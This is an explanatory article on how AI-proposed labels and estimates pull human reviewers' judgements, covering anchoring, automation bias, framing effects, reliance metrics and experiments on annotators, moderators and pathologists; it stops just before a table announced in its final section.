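# How AI Suggestions Anchor Human Judgement

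## What automation bias, anchoring and framing effects are

In many workplaces, an AI system now proposes an answer and a person checks it. Radiologists review scans flagged by software, moderators review posts that a classifier has marked as hate speech, and annotators (people who label data for research or for training AI models) review labels filled in by a model. Reviewers tend to give answers closer to the AI's proposal than they would have given alone. Researchers describe this influence using the terms anchoring, automation bias and framing effects, which come from psychology and the study of cockpits.

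Suppose a survey asks people what they do for a living, and one respondent writes that they answer the phones at a hotel and do some of the bookkeeping. A reviewer has to assign this answer to one occupation on a fixed list. When the reviewer opens the record, an AI system has already filled in "receptionist". That label is a suggestion, meaning any label, category, diagnosis or answer that an AI system shows a person who still has to decide. The list of occupations, with its definitions, is the category scheme, which qualitative researchers call a codebook. In pre-annotation, a machine labels the data first and people then correct the labels.

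To score the reviewer, the survey office needs a ground truth, which is the set of labels it treats as correct. These are often the majority verdict of several experts. The reviewer undercorrects by leaving "receptionist" in place when the ground truth is "bookkeeping clerk", and overcorrects by changing "receptionist" when it was right. Outside annotation, following wrong suggestions is usually called overreliance, and rejecting right ones is called underreliance.

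Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a screen of this kind in an experiment on greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Above a table of numbers, annotators read a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", followed by a question asking whether this was correct, which they could answer by clicking "correct" or "incorrect". ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The value, its attribution to an AI and the form of the question can each influence the answer.

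### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards a value or answer seen beforehand. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate. The wheel ran from 0 to 100 and looked random, but Collins (2025) recounts in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that the experimenters had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

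Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the first value, move towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one; the correct answer is 40,320. In five seconds a student can multiply only the first few numbers and extrapolate from that partial product, which is larger for the descending sequence.

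The hotel case differs from the wheel because a label from a decent AI system is evidence about the right answer, while a spin of the wheel has no connection to the United Nations. Moving towards evidence is often sensible, and Collins argues on this ground that following informative advice should not be called "anchoring bias" at all.

The other difference is that the wheel supplies a number. *Judgment under Uncertainty* presents adjustment from an anchor as a habit of numerical prediction. A person can move part of the way from 65 towards 30, but not from "receptionist" to "bookkeeping clerk". With labels, an observer sees only whether the person agrees with the machine. Collins points out that a person who agrees may have adjusted too little, or may defer to the machine unless something looks clearly wrong. Researchers still apply "anchoring" to labels, in the looser sense of a first answer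 that has too much influence on the last one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to do too little checking of one's own. The term comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their coworkers studied "glass cockpits", in which computers and screens had taken over much of the monitoring that crews used to do from dials. In *Automation Bias*, they described pilots using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

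This research distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated suggestion, as when the reviewer accepts a mistaken "receptionist". An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not flag it. For example, if the survey software highlights doubtful records and the reviewer skims the rest, the reviewer can miss a wrong label in an unhighlighted record.

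In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

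Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 percent of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid improved performance on most events but caused mistakes on the others that students using only the instruments rarely made.

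The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that automation bias depends as much on who seems to be in charge of checking as on beliefs about accuracy.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction from the aid, and training students that they must check every instruction made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

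Experience does not seem to eliminate automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, covers a related lapse called complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely while other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, applies the term "automation bias" to AI systems with the same meaning as before, which is over-relying on a system even in the face of contradictory information.

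### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how the same information is worded or presented. The classic example, from 1981, is also Tversky and Kahneman's. Participants were asked to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes, but described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option.

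In the hotel case, the software might tell the reviewer that the AI gets 90 out of 100 answers of this type right, or that it gets 10 out of 100 wrong. If reviewers overrule "receptionist" more often after reading the second version, the wording caused the difference, because both versions give the same error rate.

### How the effects combine on one screen

Experimenters find each effect by varying something different. To find anchoring, they change the value people see first. To find automation bias, they add or remove the machine, as Skitka did, and watch whether people still consult the other evidence. To find framing effects, they change only the presentation and keep the value and its source fixed.

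All of these effects can operate together on the emissions screen. The figure 533 gives the annotator a starting point. The words "according to the AI" may give the annotator a reason to stop looking. Asking whether the figure is correct, rather than whether it is wrong, may make agreement the easier reply. A single accepted error does not show which of these effects influenced the annotator.

Some researchers do not fully separate the terms. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias, but they measured the two separately and found both in pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. They counted a case as automation bias when wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate, and measured anchoring as the influence of the AI's number on the final estimate. The two biases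 overlap because a person who stops checking will also stay near the AI's answer. But a person can check carefully and still adjust too little, and then a reminder to check would not help.

### Algorithm aversion

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithmic suggestions and prefer human judgement even where the algorithm is better. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. A reviewer who has just seen the AI label a heart surgeon as a butcher may start overruling correct labels.

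Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could modify its forecasts. Collins reanalysed their data and found that among people who chose the model and could change ten of its forecasts, the changes increased the average error. When people could only shift forecasts by a limited amount, they were about as accurate as the model. Collins concludes from this and other work that the usual problem is that people make too little use of good advice. That is plausible for statistical forecasting, where models tend to beat people, but less obviously so for a task such as reading a vague job description.

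The same reviewer can show both tendencies. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that task difficulty and the person's knowledge of AI affect which one dominates. If a warning meant to reduce automation bias makes reviewers suspicious of every label, it could reduce undercorrection but increase overcorrection by as much.

### Dependent verification in survey coding

Statistical offices met the same problem decades ago, when the suggestions came from people rather than machines. Censuses and labour surveys collect answers in words, and clerks called coders turn them into numbered categories. Because coders make mistakes, offices had other coders check the work. In "dependent verification", a second coder sees the first coder's code and decides whether to keep or change it. In "independent verification", other coders work from the original answer without seeing earlier codes, and the office chooses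 the final code by a rule such as a majority vote.

Verifiers who saw the first code left many errors in place. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports the office's rule of thumb that half of all wrong codes survived verification. The supporting figures include an evaluation of the 1965 Swedish census. Three skilled coders separately recoded a sample, and the evaluation treated their majority verdict as correct. In one part of the sample, the original coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 answers about a person's relationship to the head of the household, and 9 remained after verification. For industry, a harder variable with a three-digit code, they had made 80 errors in 548 answers, and 53 remained.

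Lyberg warns that these figures probably make dependent verification look weaker than it is, because the majority was sometimes two against one and the losing code was defensible. The counts alone also do not establish that seeing the first code caused the misses, since a confusing answer can mislead two people separately.

An American study, *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980), comes closer to isolating the cause. Experts recoded the medical conditions on a sample of death certificates. An expert who saw no earlier codes put the original coders' error rate at 4.27 percent, after an adjustment for the expert's own errors. Another expert, who saw two earlier sets of codes for the same certificates, put it at 3.05 percent. Ordinary dependent verifiers put it at 3.67 percent, but they knew that someone would review their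 work, unlike in normal operations. Harris and French doubted that everyday checking could match that result without losing its cost advantage.

By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely replaced dependent with independent verification, despite the extra cost and delay. Lyberg also concluded that the better coders should code first, although offices usually had them check other people's work. Suppose one group of coders has a 10 percent error rate, another has 20 percent, and verifiers from either group catch half of all errors. Then 10 percent of codes end up wrong if the better group checks, but only 5 percent if it codes first. Managers resisted the idea. If the same arithmetic holds for pre-annotation, the quality of the final labels depends heavily on the machine that labels first, and human review offers less protection against a poor machine than the word "review" implies.

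In 2012 Lyberg, Stephanie Eckman and two coauthors set out four principles to explain why dependent verification goes wrong. Beck and colleagues restate them and carry them over to AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a proposed code without evaluating it fully.
- People decide by rules of thumb. A reviewer who found the first few labels correct may presume that the rest are too.
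- Liking, similarity and trust can override reasoning, so the reviewer's feelings about the source affect the verdict on the label.
- People expect logic in a system and not randomness. A strange label looks as if there must be a reason for it.

The first three lead to predictions that an experiment on annotators can test. Beck and colleagues did not derive a test for the fourth because they could not observe whether an annotator assumed a hidden logic or just missed the error.

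### Accepting a label and accepting a scheme

Everything so far concerns a choice within a fixed list. The reviewer in the hotel case may doubt "receptionist", but assumes that the answer fits exactly one of the listed occupations. The list itself can cause errors. When Statistics Sweden traced the causes of wrong industry codes in its labour force survey, it attributed only about 24 percent of them wholly to the coder. Most came from the category scheme or the aids that coders used to apply it.

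After the 1970 census, the office merged some occupational categories that had been too narrow to fit people's vague descriptions. It combined chemists with physicists, tailors with dressmakers, and telephone operators at the telephone company with those in offices. This made coding easier to control, but the data no longer distinguished chemists from physicists. Lyberg thought the loss acceptable because the narrow categories had been unrealistic, though a researcher studying chemists might have disagreed.

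An AI system can propose a coding scheme as well as individual labels, and a person who accepts the scheme also accepts its choice of categories. A poor scheme affects every record, whereas a wrong label affects only one. A second coder using the same scheme can catch a wrong label but not a flaw in the scheme, because both coders choose from the same categories. For example, if the scheme has no place to record that a respondent does two jobs, a reviewer could correct every label perfectly and still be unable to record it. Undercorrection and overcorrection are also hard to apply to schemes, because both assume a ground truth and there may be several defensible ways to categorize the same material.

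## How the pull of a suggestion is measured, and when following it is a mistake

When the correct answer is known, researchers can measure how far a suggestion moved a person's answer and whether the answer improved. Improvement depends on the quality of the advice, not on how far the person moved.

Measuring how far a suggestion moves someone's answer requires knowing their initial answer, so in most experiments people answer once before they see the suggestion and once after. The design comes from research on advice between people, in which a "judge" makes the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people choose when to rely on AI, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure.

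### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a moderator estimates that 40 percent of the posts in a batch break the rules, sees an AI estimate of 70 percent, and settles on 55. The moderator has moved 15 of the 30 points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person kept the first estimate, and 1 means the person adopted the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares several measures of reliance and concludes that weight of advice is the only one that extends to numerical estimates.

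The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. A moderator who starts at 69, sees 70 and ends at 72 gets a weight of 3, although the estimate has hardly changed. Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can also reflect real behaviour. If the moderator goes from 40 to 85 after seeing 70, the weight is 1.5. If the moderator distrusts the AI and drops from 40 to 30, the weight is about −0.33.

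Rosbach and colleagues describe several ways around these problems, each with a drawback. Many researchers clip the values, changing those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. This hides the difference between ignoring advice and moving away from it. Others divide the size of the person's move by the sum of that move and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows direction. If the advice is 70, a moderator who drops from 40 to 30 and one who rises from 40 to 46 both score 0.2. A regression over many cases avoids the division by estimating how strongly final answers depend on first estimates and on the advice. These two effects are hard to separate when the person and the AI work from the same information, because their estimates rise and fall together.

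The same average weight can also come from different responses. A group averages 0.5 if everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or if half the people adopt it completely and the other half ignore it.

What weight would be right? Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that people should move about halfway towards well-meant, independent advice, and research showing that they typically move only about 30 percent of the way. Halfway is the best choice only if the person and the advisor are equally accurate. For two unbiased estimates with independent errors, the weight that minimizes the expected squared error is

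best weight on the advice = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the moderator's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the AI's have one of 5, the best weight to give the AI's rating is 100/125, or 0.8. If the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best weight is 100/500, or 0.2. A moderator who moves halfway toward the AI's rating in both cases gives the more accurate AI too little weight and the less accurate one too much. Weight of advice measures the size of the pull, but identifying the pull as a bias also requires information on accuracy.

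The two-step procedure also affects what it measures. People tend to give their own estimate too much weight compared with an advisor's, which is called advice discounting. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two possible causes among others: people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's, and they may anchor on their first estimate and stay too close to it. People in these experiments thus have two anchors, their own estimate and the advice, and asking for a first answer strengthens the pull of their own. Some interfaces require a first answer for this reason. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before they can accept the AI's answer.

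### Overturned and rescued judgements

When answers are labels, researchers can't measure how far a person moved towards the AI's suggestion, so they count cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two common counts. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction overstates the AI's influence, since people would have reached many of the same answers alone. Neither count depends on whether the person or the AI was right.

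A consultation is negative when wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement, and positive when correct advice replaces a wrong one. In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 negative consultations (about 7 percent) and 29 positive ones among 560 AI-assisted estimates.

The rate of negative consultations depends on which cases are in the denominator. A negative consultation can happen only when the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. Suppose this situation arises in 20 of 1,000 cases and the person switches to the AI's answer every time. Negative consultations are then 2 percent of all cases but 100 percent of the cases where they were possible. If the AI is accurate, the rate across all cases can therefore be reassuringly low even when people never catch its mistakes.

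For numerical estimates, researchers must also decide what counts as correct. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value. Under that rule, a change from 26 to 24 percent can count as a negative consultation, but a change from 80 to 30 percent does not. When weeks pass between the two answers, as in that experiment, some reversals will be ordinary inconsistency.

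### Appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates that use the correct denominators:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

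Someone who always picked the better of the two answers would score 1 on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because it's impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Older studies often scored only the AI's answer and the final answer. The table below, adapted from Raees and Papangelis, compares the two approaches.

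| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Scored without the first answer | Scored by Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
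| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The top row shows why the first answer matters. The older scoring counts a person as overrelying even if their first answer was already wrong and the AI only confirmed it. The newer scoring misses some cases when the category list is long. A reviewer might start with one wrong occupation and switch to a different wrong one that the AI proposed. The AI influenced that answer, but neither rate includes it.

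Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI judged 86 percent of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers gave each person 16 reviews chosen so that it was right on only half. Participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 percent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 percent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong.

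The two rates together suggest that these participants mostly stuck with their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They kept their correct answer 71.9 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, so they gave it up 28.1 percent of the time. They switched to correct advice at nearly the same rate, 29.6 percent. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) makes this comparison by dividing the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Here the ratio is about 1.05, where 1 would mean no ability to distinguish good advice from bad.

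Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9 percent, a borderline statistically significant difference from the first group, and their relative self-reliance was about the same. The ratio rose to about 1.27, so the highlighted words may have helped a little.

### Why people move towards a suggestion

None of these measures shows why someone's judgement moved towards a suggestion. Suppose three reviewers read the hotel worker's answer from earlier, and all keep the AI's label, "receptionist". The first starts from the label, considers a few similar occupations and stops too soon. The second reads the answer with "receptionist" in mind, notices the phones and overlooks the bookkeeping. The third assumes that the AI is usually right and hardly reads the answer. Psychologists would call these insufficient adjustment, selective recall and deference.

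Tversky and Kahneman originally explained anchoring as **insufficient adjustment** from the anchor. If adjusting takes effort, people with less time or energy should stay closer to the anchor. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites experiments in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less, but its own experiment found that the grogginess of being woken at night did not strengthen anchoring. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reviews other studies that found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment, where the experimenter supplies the anchor.

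**Selective recall** is how the selective accessibility model explains anchoring. *Anchoring Revisited* illustrates it with the question of whether Germany's mean annual temperature is above or below 20°C. People first test whether it is 20°C, which brings to mind facts that fit a warm country, and those facts then influence their estimate. *Perceptual anchoring effects* challenges this account because it found anchoring when people estimated proportions they could see, with no need to search their memories. Annotators also usually have the evidence on the screen, so selective reading may matter more for them than selective recall.

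One explanation for anchoring is a form of deference, in which participants expect a cooperative experimenter to mention only plausible values. This cannot explain why a number from a wheel of fortune influenced participants, who had no reason to trust the wheel. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* also describes findings that don't fit this explanation, because anchors influence people who have been told to disregard them and even people who see them too briefly to notice. Deference is a much more plausible explanation when the suggestion comes from an AI system with a known record.

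Researchers have proposed other mechanisms specific to numerical anchors. Large anchors may bring large numbers to mind. Scale distortion theory holds that an anchor changes how people use a response scale but not their impression of the object. According to *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds affects a later estimate of a giraffe's weight in pounds, but rating the raccoon on a seven-point scale does not. If the theory is right, an AI's severity score could raise a moderator's score for a post without making the post seem worse to them.

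To separate these processes, experimenters need data other than final answers. They could keep the suggestion the same and change only its stated source. If people are deferring, they should agree much less often when they learn that the suggestion was drawn at random, whereas adjustment and selective recall should leave some of the effect in place. It would also help to record what people open, read and later remember. People who recall selectively should remember more of the evidence that supports the suggestion, while those who defer should open little evidence of any kind. When the suggestion is a number, deference should also produce many exact copies of it, and adjustment should produce answers partway towards it.

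Varying how much time people have is a less decisive test. More time lets them adjust further from the suggestion, but it also lets someone who had been deferring to it read the case.

### Rastogi and colleagues' experiments

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, nevertheless chose time as their way of studying anchoring on AI. They began with a mathematical model of someone who combines the data on a case with an AI's prediction:

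P(answer | data, AI) ∝ P(data | answer)^α × P(AI's prediction | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The last term is what the person believed beforehand. If all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, with the data and the AI treated as independent sources, and the person weights each source according to its reliability. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring bias as a β greater than 1, which gives the AI too much weight. Since nobody can observe β, they instead measured how often people agreed with the AI, which should increase with β.

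In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, along with the prediction of a simple statistical model. They practised on 15 students and learned the correct result each time. The researchers told them that this AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but its accuracy on the pool of test cases was 66.5 percent.

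The test covered 36 students. For eight of them, the researchers reversed a correct prediction before showing it to participants, which lowered the accuracy of the displayed predictions to 58.3 percent. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early. The time limits were grouped in blocks, and the order of the blocks varied from person to person.

On the eight reversed predictions, participants overruled the AI 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that time helps people adjust away from an anchor. The evidence is thin, because the estimated effect of each extra second was 0.01, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.018. Collins notes that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance and reported only one statistical test of the pattern. The experiment also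 had no group working without the AI, so it cannot show whether extra time weakened the anchor or just helped people read the student's record.

The second experiment had 479 participants and, unlike the first, included a group without AI. This time the researchers gave participants three useful facts that the AI didn't have, including weekly study hours, so people could improve on its predictions. They again told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but it was right on 60 percent of the 40 test cases. Some groups got 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident.

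| Group in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, about 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure, and its confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

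When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people who saw the prediction did far worse than people working alone. Extra time made little difference unless participants also saw that the AI's confidence was low. The design cannot separate the effect of that information from that of the extra time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group, because the AI's correct predictions helped people about as much as its mistakes hurt them.

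### Was it a mistake to follow the AI?

Participants did worse when the AI's predictions were wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence of anchoring bias. Collins objects that the participants had good reason to follow the AI, because the researchers had told them it was 85 percent accurate and the practice cases had confirmed this. Collins sees no reason to call people biased when they were misled by false information and acted on it sensibly.

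A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose a participant reads a student's record and is 70 percent sure that the student will pass, but the AI predicts a fail. The participant's odds for a pass are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. An AI that is 85 percent accurate gives odds of 85 to 15 for a fail, or about 5.7 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, dividing 5.7 by 2.3 gives combined odds of about 2.4 to 1 for a fail, which is a probability of 71 percent. The participant should follow the AI here, and overrule it only when more than 85 percent sure of a pass.

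With the true figure of 58.3 percent, the AI's odds would be only 1.4 to 1, and the participant should stick with a pass, which has a probability of about 63 percent. The same participant with the same record should give opposite answers under the two accuracy figures, so the false claim alone could have produced many of the errors.

The first experiment also suggests that participants gave the AI less weight than its stated accuracy warranted. Rastogi and colleagues picked the reversed cases from those of medium difficulty, where the statistical model gave the correct answer a probability of 60 to 80 percent. A well-calibrated person with the same facts would rarely have been more than 85 percent sure. Someone who believed the stated accuracy should therefore have accepted nearly all the reversed predictions, yet participants rejected about half of them even with 10 seconds to decide. They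 may have doubted the stated accuracy or been overconfident in their own reading, but in either case their behavior is hard to describe as a β greater than 1.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the comparison group never saw the AI and so gave it no weight, which corresponds to a β of 0. If people who see the AI agree with it more often, this shows only that β is above 0, while a bias in Rastogi and colleagues' sense needs a β above 1. Second, the losses come from cases selected because the AI was wrong, and any use of an imperfect AI, however sensible, will lower accuracy on its mistakes. Collins points out that the groups with AI did better than the group without it when the AI was right, as one would expect.

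An accuracy figure can justify giving a suggestion a lot of weight, but it does not justify ignoring better evidence that is easy to check. Skitka's students were not updating sensibly when they followed the automated aid over gauges they knew to be accurate. Collins's argument also cannot explain why anchors influence people who know the anchors carry no information.

A fairer experiment would tell participants the truth about the AI and vary its accuracy between groups. With two possible answers, an AI that is right half the time provides no information, so participants who know this should answer as they would without it, and any pull its suggestions still had would be a bias. At higher accuracies, researchers could compare how often people agree with the AI to how often they should under Bayes' theorem. If most of the pull comes from inflated accuracy claims, accurate figures should reduce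 it, but if people stop reading the evidence, they may need a different interface.

### Harm from errors and net gain

Even a good policy of following advice causes errors. Suppose a person is right in 70 percent of cases, an AI is right in 85 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, on average:

- Both are right in 59.5.
- The person is right and the AI is wrong in 10.5.
- The person is wrong and the AI is right in 25.5.
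- Both are wrong in 4.5.

If the person always defers, the AI overturns 10.5 correct judgements in every 100 and corrects 25.5 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 70 to 85 percent. A researcher who studied only the AI's mistakes would correctly find that the person gave up the right answer every time the AI contradicted it, even though deferring made the person much more accurate overall.

Schemmer and colleagues' rates give this person a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. The 0 looks like a complete failure of judgement, but improving on it is difficult. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees, and there are only two options, accuracy out of 100 is

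59.5 + 25.5 × (relative AI reliance) + 10.5 × (relative self-reliance)

Someone who rejects 10 percent of the correct advice loses 2.55 cases and has to catch more than 24 percent of the wrong advice to make up for it. At the rates Schemmer and colleagues measured in people who saw no explanation, accuracy would be about 74.6 percent. Those rates come from a different task and may not transfer, but they show how a reviewer who seems cautious can lose most of the benefit of a good AI.

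Suppose a person alone is right on 70 of 100 cases and an AI is right on 85. Always following the AI gains the person 15 correct answers, the difference between the two accuracies, however their errors overlap. But the overlap determines how accurate the person could be if they picked the right answer whenever either had it. If the AI failed only on cases the person also got wrong, following it would correct 15 wrong answers and change no right ones, and the highest possible accuracy would be 85 percent. If the two never failed on the same case, always following the AI would correct 30 wrong answers but replace 15 right ones with wrong ones, and the highest possible accuracy would be 100 percent. If their errors were independent, it would be 95.5 percent.

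Reaching the ceiling also requires some way to recognize the AI's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if people can't detect any pattern in the mistakes, they do best to follow the AI always if it is more accurate than they are on average, and never if it is less accurate. Mistakes are sometimes recognizable. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy on a fact-checking task from the AI's 87.7 percent to 89.3 percent by sending people the cases on which the AI was least confident.

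The arithmetic so far treats all errors as equally serious. If overturning a correct judgement does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, always deferring to the AI leads to worse outcomes in this example, even though it raises accuracy. This could happen if the AI's mistakes were mostly missed problems and the person's were mostly false alarms. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore evaluates reliance by the payoff of people's decisions rather than by how often they accept advice. It reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews that had measured trust by the acceptance rate. Because the AI was consistently better than the participants, the experiment was a poor test of whether the two could do better together than either could alone.

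### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. To compare results across different tasks, the analysis expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g.

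People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

In one set of tasks in the analysis, an AI was correct on 73 percent of hotel reviews, people alone on 55 percent, and people with the AI on 69 percent, worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, an AI with the same accuracy raised people from 81 to 90 percent, better than either alone. If the errors were independent, someone who always chose correctly between the AI's answer and their own would have reached about 88 percent on the reviews and 95 percent on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the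 AI.

These results support Collins's view that people often make too little use of good advice. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On a task with right and wrong answers, that person can be less accurate than the AI only if the correct suggestions they reject outnumber the wrong ones they fix. Overreliance may still have been common, since a reviewer can accept many wrong suggestions and reject a larger number of correct ones.

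The average also covers very different experiments. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from tasks with fixed options, like those annotators choose from when they label. In these tasks, people and AI together did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the combination did 0.19 standard deviations better, but that result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

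Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They drew 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI outperformed people and when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but these comparisons between studies do not show what caused the difference.

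Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI help raised people's performance, but not whether they would have done even better by accepting every suggestion.

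## What happens when annotators review AI-proposed labels

In data annotation, reviewers' answers usually become the ground truth. If an AI system influenced those answers, it also affects whatever people later do with the labels, such as training a new model or measuring the old one's accuracy.

### Labelling conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence in an experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about the pandemic and how they had decided whether to get vaccinated. Community workers had written 20 labels for these conversations. One label, "Employers", applies when a speaker mentions a workplace as a factor in a health decision. A quote could receive several labels or none.

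Five workers labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had proposed. Some workers saw a list headed "Suggested tags", some saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and some saw the proposed labels already highlighted among the answer options.

The table gives the share of GPT-4's labels that the workers also chose.

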